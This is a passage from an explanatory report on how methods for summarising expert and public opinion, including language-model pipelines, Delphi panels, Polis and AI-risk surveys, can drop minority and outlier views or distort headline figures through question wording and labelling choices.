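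For the minority test, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions. One asked whether the Trump administration's tariffs would have a positive or negative effect on the US economy and society. The other asked "How has AI changed your life?", which is about personal experience rather than risk. They identified minorities in two ways.

Participants first reported whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. Those who said it did formed the self-described minority, and those who said it didn't or weren't sure formed the other group.

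The researchers then used software to look for unusual answers. It compared each answer's embedding, the numbers that represent its meaning, with those of its 20 nearest neighbours, and counted an answer as unusual if it had more empty space around it than its neighbours did. They ran this separately for people who were positive, negative and neutral about tariffs, and flagged the most unusual tenth of each group, 108 people in all. The AI question had no sides to take, so they sorted those answers into eight topics and searched within each one.

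| How much lower the group scored on representativeness (scale from 0 to 1) | Tariffs | AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who described their own view as a minority one | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| People whose answers the software found unusual | About 0.03 | About 0.04 |
| Random groups of similar size | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

The random groups show that the gaps don't come merely from comparing a small group with a large one. The researchers also repeated the software test on all ten questions, with 300 opinions each. Unusual answers scored about 0.036 lower on average. The gap was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model, so switching to another company's model would not have removed it.

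The prompt asked the models for an overall summary of the comments, with percentages instead of absolute numbers, and didn't mention rare views. The results therefore describe what models from 2025 did by default. A prompt that asked for uncommon arguments might have narrowed the gap, but the researchers didn't test one. Scores rose with the number of opinions a model had to summarise, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

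### Why the two minorities were different people

Few people both described themselves as being in the minority and wrote an unusual answer. The number of people in both groups, divided by the number in at least one, was 9.0% for tariffs and 9.6% for AI. The researchers also report an intersection rate of 1.8% for tariffs. If that is a share of all 1,000 participants, about 18 people were in both groups, and the self-described minority must have had about 110 members. Two unrelated groups of 108 and 110 people would share about 12 members by chance, so feeling outnumbered was only slightly related to writing an unusual answer.

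In the paper, some participants misjudged how common their answers were. One who felt in the minority was unsure what tariffs would do and wanted more data, as did many others. Another used AI as a judgement-free place to talk about post-traumatic stress and felt alone, although emotional support was a common theme. Participants had not seen each other's answers, so they were guessing what most Americans thought. Someone who wrote that tariffs help to restart conversations about race, and someone who used AI to brew kombucha, gave unusual answers but did not feel in the minority.

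The method for finding unusual answers also made a large overlap unlikely. The software searched within each side of the tariff question, so a person on the less popular side who gave that side's usual reason would not stand out, even though she might well have told the researchers that most Americans disagreed with her. Asking people whether others disagree with them is closer to finding minority views, and the software search is closer to finding outliers in content. An analyst who uses only one method could miss most of the people the other would find.

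### How large the gaps are

DeliberationJudge's scale from 0 to 1 covers eight points of the researchers' original scale, so one point on the five-point rating equals 0.125. The largest gap, 0.08, is about two thirds of a point, the gaps of 0.03 to 0.04 are between a quarter and a third, and the 0.02 gap for AI is about a sixth. These differences are small, but the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07 in their overall scores.

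An average can hide how the loss is distributed. Suppose leaving out someone's view entirely gives that person a loss of 0.5. Leaving out 8% of the unusual answers and treating the rest normally would then produce a gap of 0.04, but so could describing everyone's view slightly worse. The averages can't distinguish between these cases, though the first would be much more serious for anyone who wants every argument included.

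The scores also come from a trained model, DeliberationJudge, and not from the people whose views were being summarised. On questions like those it was trained on, its representativeness scores had a correlation of 0.47 with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible working, the correlation fell to 0.20. Averaging over 1,000 opinions would largely remove random errors, but DeliberationJudge may systematically give lower scores to vague or unusual opinions, whatever the summary contains. The random groups don't rule this out, because their opinions were ordinary on average. The researchers could have checked by asking the self-described minority to rate the summaries.

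Nor did they include summaries written by people, so the test doesn't show that a human analyst would have done better.

Other evidence does suggest that language models leave things out more often than they invent them. *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026) describes a pipeline that extracts claims from Twitter posts, and compares its results with those of human annotators. When the pipeline sampled posts at random, its recall, the share of the claims that it found, was 48% for posts about US elections and 51% for posts about FIFA. Recall rose to 56% and 63% when it sampled within communities of users and groups of similar posts. This sampling protects small communities that a random sample might miss, but the pipeline still overlooked more than a third of the claims. According to the paper, missed claims are harder to notice than wrong ones, because readers can check a claim in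 the summary against the posts but get no hint of one that isn't there.

### The Delphi study of 272 AI experts

DeliberationBank tests summaries of people's opinions written by somebody else, whereas experts in a Delphi study see a summary of their own opinions and can respond to it. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and rated only the risks they knew about, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, first assuming business as usual and then assuming pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards.

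Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With the safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. "Catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or comparable harm to rights or democracy, so an expert could give a risk a 15% chance of catastrophe without expecting anyone to die.

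The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, although their estimates of expected harm clustered around the middle level, "substantial". Disagreement was greater for risks with no historical record, such as misaligned AI and the concentration of power. The published figures are means, so the 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities doesn't show how the experts were split. The range around it, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows only how precisely the researchers estimated the average.

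Saeri and colleagues used a formal consensus rule for two other sets of ratings, which covered how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. Experts rated both on a five-point scale. Consensus required at least 90% of them to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to choose the median itself (the supplement gives the second figure as more than 50%). This rule allows substantial dissent. If 100 experts rate how vulnerable the public is to fraud, and 61 give 5, 29 give 4 and ten give 1, the result counts as consensus that the public is extremely vulnerable, even though a tenth of the panel thinks it isn't vulnerable at all. The researchers didn't apply the rule to severity because they thought it unsuitable for probabilities spread over several levels.

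Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of everyone's ratings and the anonymous written comments. A summary written by a language model appeared above the comments. For misaligned AI, it described both the experts who feared rapid catastrophe and those who thought the risk implausible. Anyone who distrusted the summary could open the full list of comments below it. This is an advantage for outliers, because an expert with an unusual argument could show it to everyone who rated the same risk.

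At least some experts changed their ratings after reading the reasons others gave in their comments. One first rated education as minimally vulnerable to the risks of many AI agents interacting, then changed the rating to highly vulnerable. Others kept their positions. Without more information, nobody can tell whether an expert who moves towards the group has learned something or grown tired of being the exception. Anonymity removes the pressure to agree with famous colleagues, but the histogram still shows each expert how far their rating is from the others'.

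The article reports the final ratings but not the spread after each round, so readers can't tell how much the ratings narrowed. Of the 272 experts, 58 did not complete all three rounds. If people with unusual views were more likely to leave, the panel would appear to converge even if nobody had changed their mind. The team's published data may make it possible to check this.

The published comments are also less varied than the ones the experts saw. The supplement prints three to five excerpts for each risk, and the first criterion for choosing them was that they reflect a pattern found among several experts. A reason that only one expert gave would not meet this criterion, even if it was a good one.

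### Harm to AI systems

One of the 24 risks was the mistreatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer, which the study calls AI welfare. The severity scale described each level of harm in ten areas, including deaths and injuries, financial loss, privacy and human rights, but none covered harm to an AI system. The instructions told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights, and several commented that their ratings reflected confusion about the question more than a view of the risk.

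The ratings of vulnerability had the same problem. Experts could choose among seven kinds of actor, such as developers, governments and users, but all were people or organisations. The experts also disagreed about whether the question on responsibility meant harm to AI systems or to humans.

The written comments include views that the numbers missed. One expert gave a more than 99.999% chance that the risk amounts to nothing, but added that if AI systems could suffer, the suffering might far exceed that of all factory farming. Five severity levels and whole percentage points can't record this view properly, because its probability rounds to zero and the top level doesn't distinguish a million deaths from something vastly worse. Another expert thought current systems almost certainly have no welfare, and worried instead about harmful decisions by people who believe they do. A third expert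 ranked the neglect of AI welfare among the three most concerning risks overall.

Someone who had only the ratings would have reported that experts thought AI welfare was unimportant. Saeri and colleagues read the comments, warned against that interpretation, and reported the ratings in the supplement instead of the main charts. That was probably the right decision, but readers who look only at the main charts, which show 23 risks, won't know that experts gave any views on AI welfare.

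In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 57% of the experts agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have welfare that we should care about. This concern may be common among experts, but the Delphi scale had no place for it. A position can therefore be left out because of how the form is designed, as well as because few people hold it.

### Reporting camps separately

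The simplest way to fix a misleading average is to publish a separate average for each group. Severin Field, who ran the survey with the 57% result, divided his 111 experts by occupation. The table gives each group's average agreement with three statements, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Everyone | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.13 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
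| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 2.98 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 2.54 | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Safety researchers disagree strongly that catastrophic risks are overstated, but they were only about 9% of those who gave their occupation. If Field had left them out, the overall average would have risen only slightly, from 3.13 to about 3.3. The separate columns show their view without implying that it is common.

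A single answer can also noticeably change a small camp's average. All nine of the safety researchers' averages in the survey are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered these questions. If one of the seven had chosen 5 instead of 1, the average would have been 0.57 higher. Most of them also came from the same fellowship in Cambridge, so they may agree with each other more than safety researchers elsewhere do. An organiser who reports camps separately should print the number of people in each and, for groups this small, the individual answers.

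Occupation is only a rough guide to opinion. Some academics may see AI as a controllable tool and others as an uncontrollable agent, so results broken down by occupation can still hide a split among academics. Analysts can instead group experts by their answers, but then the choice of software and the number of groups affect which groups appear.

### Common ground on Polis

On the online platform Polis, participants write short statements and vote to agree or disagree with each other's, and software groups people who vote alike. To find common ground, Polis can multiply together the share of each group that agrees with a statement, with a small adjustment for groups that have cast few votes.

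Suppose 90 engineers and 10 hospital managers form two groups, and statements are ranked by the product of the two groups' agreement rates. If 95% of the engineers and 10% of the managers agree that engineers should decide when an AI system is safe, the statement has 86.5% support overall, but the product is only 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095. If 70% of each group agree that hospitals should be able to return a faulty system, overall support is 70% and the product is 0.49. The second statement ranks higher because both groups count equally, whatever their size.

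Multiplying the groups' agreement rates prevents the majority from presenting its own opinion as the consensus, but it doesn't preserve views that only the minority holds. If every manager and 5% of the engineers think hospital staff should be able to veto a new system, the product is 0.05, the lowest of the three. A report that listed only the top statements would omit the managers' main demand, so an analyst would also need to publish each group's most distinctive statements.

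### A proportional set of statements

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) applies social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, to written opinions and offers a formal guarantee of representation. The method uses a language model to write new statements and to predict how each participant would rate them. The aim is a short list of statements, called a slate, in which each statement expresses a whole viewpoint and represents an equal share of the participants.

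Suppose there are n participants and k statements, and the method matches each participant to one statement, so that each statement has about n/k people. The guarantee, which Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation, protects any group S of at least n/k people. If there is some statement α that every member would rate at θ or higher, then at least one member must be matched to a statement that he or she rates at θ or higher. In symbols, there must be no such group in which

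uᵢ(α) ≥ θ > uᵢ(ω(i)) for every person i in S

Here uᵢ is person i's rating and ω(i) is the statement matched to that person. The method repeats three steps until the slate is full:

1. Find the statement that does best among its n/k keenest supporters, judged by the lowest rating any of them gives it.
2. Add it to the slate and match those people to it.
3. Set them aside and continue with everyone else.

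Suppose the six invented experts rate four candidate statements from 0 to 6, and three of these go on the slate, so each chosen statement must represent two experts.

| Candidate statement | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People will be careful enough to prevent a disaster | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AI will help people make weapons | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| People are using AI before anyone has tested it properly | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
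| We may lose control of systems more capable than we are | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The first round is decided by each statement's second-highest rating, which is 5 for care and weapons, 4 for testing and 2 for loss of control. The tie can go either way. If the method picks care, it sets A and B aside, and weapons wins the second round with support from C and E. Testing then does best with the remaining two, D and F, because the lower of their two ratings for it is 3. The final slate contains care, weapons and testing.

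F, who gave a 60% chance of disaster, is matched to a statement that she rates 3, while the one she rates 6 is missing. The guarantee would help her only if one other person felt the same. The language model might improve her position a little by writing a new statement for the last two experts, such as "We are releasing systems that nobody has tested and nobody may be able to stop". If D rated it 5 and F rated it 4, the new statement would replace the testing statement, but D's worry about poor countries would still be missing.

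The length of the slate therefore determines which minorities the guarantee protects. With five statements, a group needs at least 20% of the participants to be protected. Twelve experts in a panel of 200 who share D's worry would need a slate of at least 17 statements, and one expert with a unique argument would need 200. In a docket of 10,068 comments, a theme that 50 people raise would need 202 statements. Even for a group that is large enough, the guarantee requires only that one member be satisfied.

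Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy, with 100 US residents and the model GPT-4o. Three of the five resulting statements supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it to be legal in cases of special hardship. A new group of 100 residents then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each. Eighty-four people said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two of seven ratings, compared with 78 for a set of statements that GPT-4o wrote in a single step after reading the same answers. The simple prompt came close on a subject where the main positions are well known, but AI risk may be harder because people's positions on it are less settled.

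The trial also shows that a proportional slate can leave out a small group's view. Five participants gave the highest rating to a statement on the other slate that called for criminalising abortion in all cases, and rated their own statement lower. A group needed 20 people to be entitled to a statement, so their slate was fair to them by the standard of proportion. Someone who thinks every distinct position deserves a place would still object that theirs was missing.

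GPT-4o had trouble finding people who agreed with each other, and Fish and colleagues gave that task to clustering software. A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), reports the same difficulty and uses GPT-4o only to write a statement for a group already formed. Newer models may do better. Fish and colleagues also suggest a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model. Participants would vote on each other's statements alongside the slate, and the organisers would adopt it only if no participant's statement showed that the slate had broken the guarantee.

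Their proofs also apply to pipelines that summarise comments in batches. With 10,000 people and a slate of five statements, no method can be sure of meeting the guarantee if the model processes comments from at most 1,600 people at a time, however many batches there are. The proof relies on an unlikely situation in which every batch has some statement that only its own members like. If opinions are more orderly, random samples will almost certainly be enough, and the sample size needed doesn't grow with the number of participants.

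A language model asked which viewpoints a summary is missing may overlook some of them itself. When Spangher and colleagues asked models to comment on proposed US rules, only 18% to 30% of the feedback matched what people had written. Most models agreed least with labour unions, in some cases with as little as 26% of their claims, while agreement with government commenters reached 68%. These models were writing comments, not summarising them, but a model that tends to overlook unions' arguments is a poor judge of whether a summary has left them out. Asking it to search the original comments for contrary views would be safer.

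### Ranking the four methods

The ranking below is provisional because DeliberationBank tested only language models. It assumes a few hundred written answers, enough time to read them all, and competent use of each method.

| Rank | Minority views | Outliers in content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thematic coding | Interpretive synthesis |
| 2 | Interpretive synthesis | Thematic coding |
| 3 | Language model pipeline | Language model pipeline |
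| 4 | Statistical aggregation | Statistical aggregation |

Thematic coding is best for keeping minority views because it can show both the view and how many experts hold it. If 12 of 200 experts shared D's worry about poor countries, a careful reader would probably notice it but might treat it as part of a broader theme. Coding loses this advantage if the analysts draft the codebook from a small sample.

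Close reading is the best method for keeping outliers because it can include a point that only one person made. Thematic coding can also catch an unusual argument if somebody reads everything that the coders label "other". Pipelines are weaker at this. For example, the UK government's Consult tool missed most of the answers that human reviewers labelled "Other".

Pipelines move up both rankings as the material grows. A team with a week to read 10,000 comments might get through 300 of them. A model that reads all 10,000 would probably find more minority views, even with the gaps that DeliberationBank measured. The team could also use software to find unusual comments and then read those itself.

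Statistical aggregation ranks last because it leaves out experts' reasons, but the ranking changes when the outlier is a number. If one expert estimates 60% and the others 5%, a histogram shows the 60% exactly as given, while a reader or a language model might reduce it to "one expert was more pessimistic". The median barely reflects such an estimate, so analysts should publish the full set of answers alongside it.

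Comparing the methods directly would require a different test from the usual one. Najera and colleagues note that researchers generally judge language models on public comments by their agreement with human labels. A model can agree with nearly all of those labels and still miss every rare argument, because rare arguments have few labels. Accuracy scores also can't show whether the list of categories was fair.

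A better test would start with 200 experts' written answers about AI risk. The organisers would add thirteen answers of their own, twelve that share an uncommon argument and one with an argument that nobody else makes. Two close readers, two coding teams and two pipelines would then separately summarise the full set at the same length. The organisers would record which summaries included each added argument and whether they described it correctly, then repeat the test with different arguments to reduce the role of luck.

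The experts should also rate the summaries without knowing which method produced them. Organisers could compare the self-described minority, the people with unusual answers and a random group, as DeliberationBank did, but using the experts' ratings directly instead of a trained model. A panel of this size would be too small to rely on ratings alone. If ratings vary by about a point around their average, it would need roughly 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.04 on DeliberationBank's scale. Few expert panels have that many dissenters, so the added arguments would provide most of the evidence.

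## Where the curator's choices change the result

In a test like that, every method would start from the same 200 answers to the same question. In an ordinary project, the curator first chooses the question and the people to ask. She then chooses the categories, and often a model and a prompt, before choosing the headline figure. Researchers have measured the effects of several of these choices, and some of the largest effects on AI forecasts come from the choice of question.

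### Tasks, occupations and extinction

The 2047 date in the 2023 AI Impacts survey came from asking respondents when machines could do every task. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

| What machines can do | 10% chance (2023 survey) | 50% chance (2023 survey) | 50% chance (2022 survey) |
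|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The 2023 survey's 50% dates, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, are 69 years apart, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Some may also have pictured employers replacing their staff, although the question was about what would be feasible. Whatever the cause, a minister who hears only the first date will plan differently from one who hears only the second.

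The answer format also changed the forecast. Researchers who received fixed probabilities and filled in the years gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task within 17 years. For those who received fixed years and filled in the probabilities, the figure was 34 years. Both are lower than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022, so the finding that researchers now expected human-level AI sooner doesn't depend on the format. Repeating a question gives better evidence of how opinion has changed than any single version gives of when human-level AI will arrive.

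Grace and colleagues also used three versions of their extinction question, and each respondent who got the question saw one version at random.

| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

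Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind. But the group asked about loss of control gave a median estimate twice as high, probably because a specific cause is easier to imagine than a general one. If the wording made no difference, a gap this large between the groups' means would occur less than 1% of the time, and the 2022 survey had the same pattern. A curator who wanted a more alarming headline could have doubled the survey's best-known figure by quoting the answer to the loss-of-control question instead.

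Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case from 2023, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when they saw example odds for other unlikely events. Such examples probably wouldn't have lowered AI researchers' estimates as much, because researchers work with numbers, which may make them less susceptible, and those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates.

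### A share reported as a probability

The wording of a question also determines what its answers mean. In the first wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in summer 2025, experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-winning novels and no freelance software engineer can outperform it. The organisers then asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

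Forecasting what share of a panel will choose a scenario is different from estimating the probability of that scenario. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share she expects is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, which is higher than her probability, while the single most likely share is 10%. Inferring a probability from a forecast share is even harder, because someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, would also answer 23%.

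Critics found the mistake by comparing the report's text with the question printed near its end. One reader first noticed that the text left out the words "best matching", and then that the organisers had never asked for a probability. A member of the team accepted the first point but defended presenting the results as probabilities. A second reader worked through the arithmetic, noticed that a footnote described yet another question, and raised the problem with the team. By early December 2025 the institute that runs the panel had changed both the paper and its announcement. Both now give the result as the average expert expecting 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

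The team asked about the panel's votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the organisers can count the votes and score each forecast against them. The team also argued that one question out of 18 had little effect on the report's main findings. That is fair to the report as a whole, but many people quoted this question's figure, and the announcement contrasted it with the bold predictions of AI company leaders.

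The correction changed how the institute describes the answers, but nobody can tell which question the respondents had in mind. One respondent, a superforecaster, said he had misread the question. The organisers kept it, though they had dropped a question about AI in classrooms. The critics also objected that people who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no separate option. The team replied that the phrase "best matching" covered them, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

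### The same scenarios put to other economists

Karger and colleagues reused the three scenarios in their survey of economists and others, but asked a better question. They asked for the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice of an expert panel at the end of 2030. The economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14%.

The new wording may not explain the fall from 23% to 14%, because different people answered. In February 2026 the expert panel received an abridged version of the economists' survey. The median economist on the panel gave the rapid scenario 20%, compared with 10% in the separate survey. Karger and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from the make-up of the two groups or from timing, since one survey took three weeks and the other ran from October to February. The separate survey also told its respondents that an earlier panel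 had given an average of about 22%, which may have influenced them.

The median across all the panel's experts was 20% in February 2026, the same as in its first wave. This fits the critics' suspicion that many people had treated the share as a probability from the start, although opinions could also have changed in the months between.

The two groups of economists were much closer in their forecasts of annual economic growth up to 2030 if progress is rapid. The median forecast was 3.0% on the panel and 3.3% in the separate survey. They mainly disagreed about how likely rapid progress is. The choice of sample can therefore matter a lot for one question and hardly at all for another.

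Expanding the AI Impacts survey from two publication venues to six had no notable effect on opinion, according to Grace and colleagues. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. That difference is large, but it is only about a sixth of the gap between forecasts from questions about tasks and from questions about occupations.

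### Categories for comments on a food rule

After the answers are collected, someone has to sort them. Najera and colleagues had four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium) name the main argument of each of the 1,260 comments on the US food rule in a word or two of their own, before giving them a codebook. The researchers ran five versions of the prompt on each model, grouped similar labels, and compared the groups that each model used most often for each comment. Every model agreed with the human labels more than 92% of the time on whether a commenter supported or opposed the rule.

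The models then repeated the task with the codebook, which nutrition researchers had drawn up for an earlier study of the same comments.

| How the four models divided | Models' own labels | Expert codebook |
|---|---|---|
| All chose the same theme | 1.4% of comments | 29.9% |
| Two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Disagreed about support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

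Najera and colleagues conclude that the codebook suppresses deep disagreement instead of resolving it. Defenders of thematic coding would say that the codebook clarifies, because two coders without agreed definitions will also use different words for the same idea, and writing the definitions down settles those differences without hiding anything.

The examples in the study partly support the defenders. A convenience store worker objected to the rule, and one model labelled the argument "small store burden" while two others labelled it "small business impact". Software that groups similar labels may or may not merge these, depending on how strictly the analyst sets it. When the researchers reworded the prompt, on average only 13% of the labels a single model used under either wording appeared under both. The figure for two different models was 3%. So some of the 78% must come from differences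 in vocabulary. The 29.9% is also far more than chance would produce. If half of all comments fell into one category and the models picked categories at random in those proportions, all four would agree on about 6% of comments.

But the store worker argued both that stocking a fixed number of items would burden the shop and that fresh food would spoil on the shelves. One of the four models did choose "inventory waste". The rule of one main argument per comment forces a coder to drop either the burden or the waste, and the codebook makes coders more likely to drop the same one. In that sense it does suppress something. The models' own labels were as varied as if they had spread the comments evenly over 36 to 64 themes. With the codebook, the equivalent figure was about five.

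Some of the disagreement may come from model error rather than vocabulary or ambiguity. With the codebook, Gemini matched the human theme labels 70% of the time and Mistral 41%, so the two must have chosen different themes for at least 29% of the comments that people had labelled. Including a weak model makes the comments look more ambiguous than they are. Having several people apply the same codebook would help separate the causes. If the people agree on a comment and the models don't, a model is probably wrong, but if the people also disagree, the comment is probably ambiguous. Najera and colleagues had only one human reading of each comment to compare with the models' labels.

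Assigning each comment a single theme suppresses an argument when the comment makes two, but not when it makes one argument that could go under two theme names. Letting coders assign several themes to each comment would avoid most of this suppression and keep the benefit of shared definitions.

The choice of model affected the themes more than the choice of prompt did. GPT-5.4 and Gemini each produced about 235 different themes on average, Llama 162 and Mistral 137. An official reading Mistral's list would think the public had raised far fewer issues than an official reading GPT-5.4's list would, although all four models were about equally good at telling support from opposition.

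### Wrong conclusions from mostly correct labels

Analysts often label comments to compare groups, and small labelling errors can create a false difference between them. Suppose 1,000 companies and 1,000 universities comment on AI policy, and 20% of each group ask for regulation. A model misses 10% of the universities' requests and 30% of the companies', because companies phrase theirs more politely. The measured rates are then 18% for universities and 14% for companies. That difference would be statistically significant on a standard test, although the true rates are equal and the model labelled 96% of the comments correctly.

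Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, which they call "hacking" whether it happens by accident or on purpose. They had 18 models do 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain are further to the right on economics than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one the human labels led to.

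The best models tested led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for about half. Models more often missed a real difference than found a false one. Even when they correctly detected a difference, their estimates of its size were often wrong.

Some of the 31% were results close to the usual threshold for significance. The error rate for such results approached 70%, because changing a few labels is enough to reverse the conclusion. A curator can reduce the problem by reporting the size of a difference and its margin of error instead of whether it is significant. The error rate also depended heavily on the task. It was 5% for detecting humour, but over 65% for some models when classifying ideology or the way a text frames an issue. Sorting American comments into worldviews, as Carvão and colleagues did, is much closer to classifying ideology or framing than to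 detecting humour.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Baumann and colleagues found that better models made fewer such mistakes, so the rate should be lower for the best models now. They also found that high accuracy did not rule out these mistakes because, as in the example of companies and universities, it matters which texts a model gets wrong as well as how many.

Someone who wants a particular result can usually get it. By choosing among the 18 models and a few rewordings of the prompt, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where none existed, hide 98.1% of the real differences, and reverse the direction of 68.3% of them. The prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in risk that their analysis accounted for, which means that no style of prompt was reliably safer than another. A new prompt can still change the result for any one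 hypothesis in either direction, so someone can keep trying prompts until she gets the result she wants.

### Comments that models write themselves

A curator may use a model before the comments arrive, to predict what people will say and draft a list of questions or themes. The best evidence on this is the DOCKET test by Spangher and colleagues, in which only 18% to 30% of the points in model-written comments matched people's. The models criticised rules in general terms, while people cited specific provisions and evidence and described their own experience.

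The models still leaned towards government and industry, and away from labour unions, when the researchers asked them to write as a particular kind of person. Some union comments depend on knowing what happens in a workplace. If a curator drafted a codebook for an AI consultation in the same way, it would probably cover compliance costs well but cover poorly how being managed by software affects warehouse workers.

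People don't all raise the same points either, so overlap near 100% is unrealistic. But Spangher and colleagues also scored human commenters, who overlapped with every group more than the models did. A model judged whether two claims matched, and in a check of 52 pairs it agreed with a person 87% of the time. That is good enough to trust the broad pattern, but not small differences between models.

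### Choosing the headline

Even if every earlier choice was reasonable, the curator still has to decide which result goes first. The economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues gave a 47% chance to moderate progress and 14% to rapid progress. The summary adds these to get a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress, under a heading about "significant AI progress". It could just as correctly have reported an 86% chance of slow or moderate progress, or led with the median forecast for rapid progress, which was 10%.

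A curator can also choose which of AI researchers' fears to emphasise. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, far more than gave extinction a high probability. An article could lead with either result, and the choice would affect what readers think worries the field. Grace and colleagues give both the 2047 and 2116 dates in their abstract, so anyone who quotes only one could have seen the other.

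The panel's organisers have become more careful since the mistake over the 23%. In its 2026 post on AI timelines, the Forecasting Research Institute correctly explains that its question about artificial general intelligence is about whether the panel will agree that such AI exists. But the heading above that paragraph says that most experts expect it before 2100, with a median forecast of 2050. The heading leaves out the panel's vote and the condition on which the 2050 date depends. Many people read only the headings, so a curator should check them at least as strictly as the text.

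### Fixing choices in advance and comparing models

The best safeguard against a question's format distorting the result is to ask it in more than one way. Grace and colleagues gave random halves of their sample different formats and found that the format affected the answers. An organiser who uses only one version gets a tidier result but can't tell whether the format affected it.

When language models label the comments, Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their choices before seeing any results and report every combination they tried. A curator would record the model and its version, the prompt, the categories, the comparisons she plans to make and the headline figure. She can still improve the prompt on a separate batch of comments, as long as she then leaves it unchanged. This prevents her from choosing the prompt that gives the answer she wants, but the prompt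 may still be bad. If it leads the model to misread sarcasm, the model will do so throughout the ten thousand comments. She also has to check the labels against human ones, which many researchers skip. Of 85 papers in Baumann and colleagues' review that recommended labelling with language models, 48 did not address this check.

Using several models helps if the curator looks at where they differ. Najera and colleagues want the curator to record which model gave each label and have people read the comments on which the models disagree. Canada's ministry could have done this with its four models. How much reading this saves depends on what counts as a disagreement. Even with the codebook, the four models disagreed in some way on 883 of the 1,260 food comments. At two minutes each, those would take about 29 hours to read, compared with 42 hours for all the comments. Reading only those with three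 or more themes, or a disagreement over support, would take about nine hours.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because models can miss the same things. Most of the models Spangher and colleagues tested were worst at anticipating the unions, so adding another model of the same kind wouldn't have helped much. A curator who reads only the comments the models disagree on would miss any error that all the models make.

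### Correcting model labels with a hand-coded sample

Statistical correction deals with shared errors by comparing the models' labels with human ones. Suppose a model labels 1,700 of 10,000 comments, or 17%, as expressing a fear of losing control of AI. The analyst draws 500 of the 10,000 comments at random, and human coders label them without seeing the model's labels.

| | Coders find the theme | Coders don't | Total |
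|---|---|---|---|
| Model finds the theme | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Model doesn't | 10 | 400 | 410 |
| Total | 70 | 430 | 500 |

In the sample, the model finds the theme in 18% of comments and the coders find it in 14%, so the model overcounts by four points. The analyst applies that correction to the whole docket:

corrected share = 17% + (14% − 18%) = 13%

Design-based supervised learning, one of the methods that Baumann and colleagues tested, makes the same correction comment by comment, so that the analyst can use the result in any later comparison. Comments outside the sample keep the model's label, which is 1 if the theme is there and 0 if it isn't. For a comment in the sample,

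corrected label = model's label + (coders' label − model's label) / π

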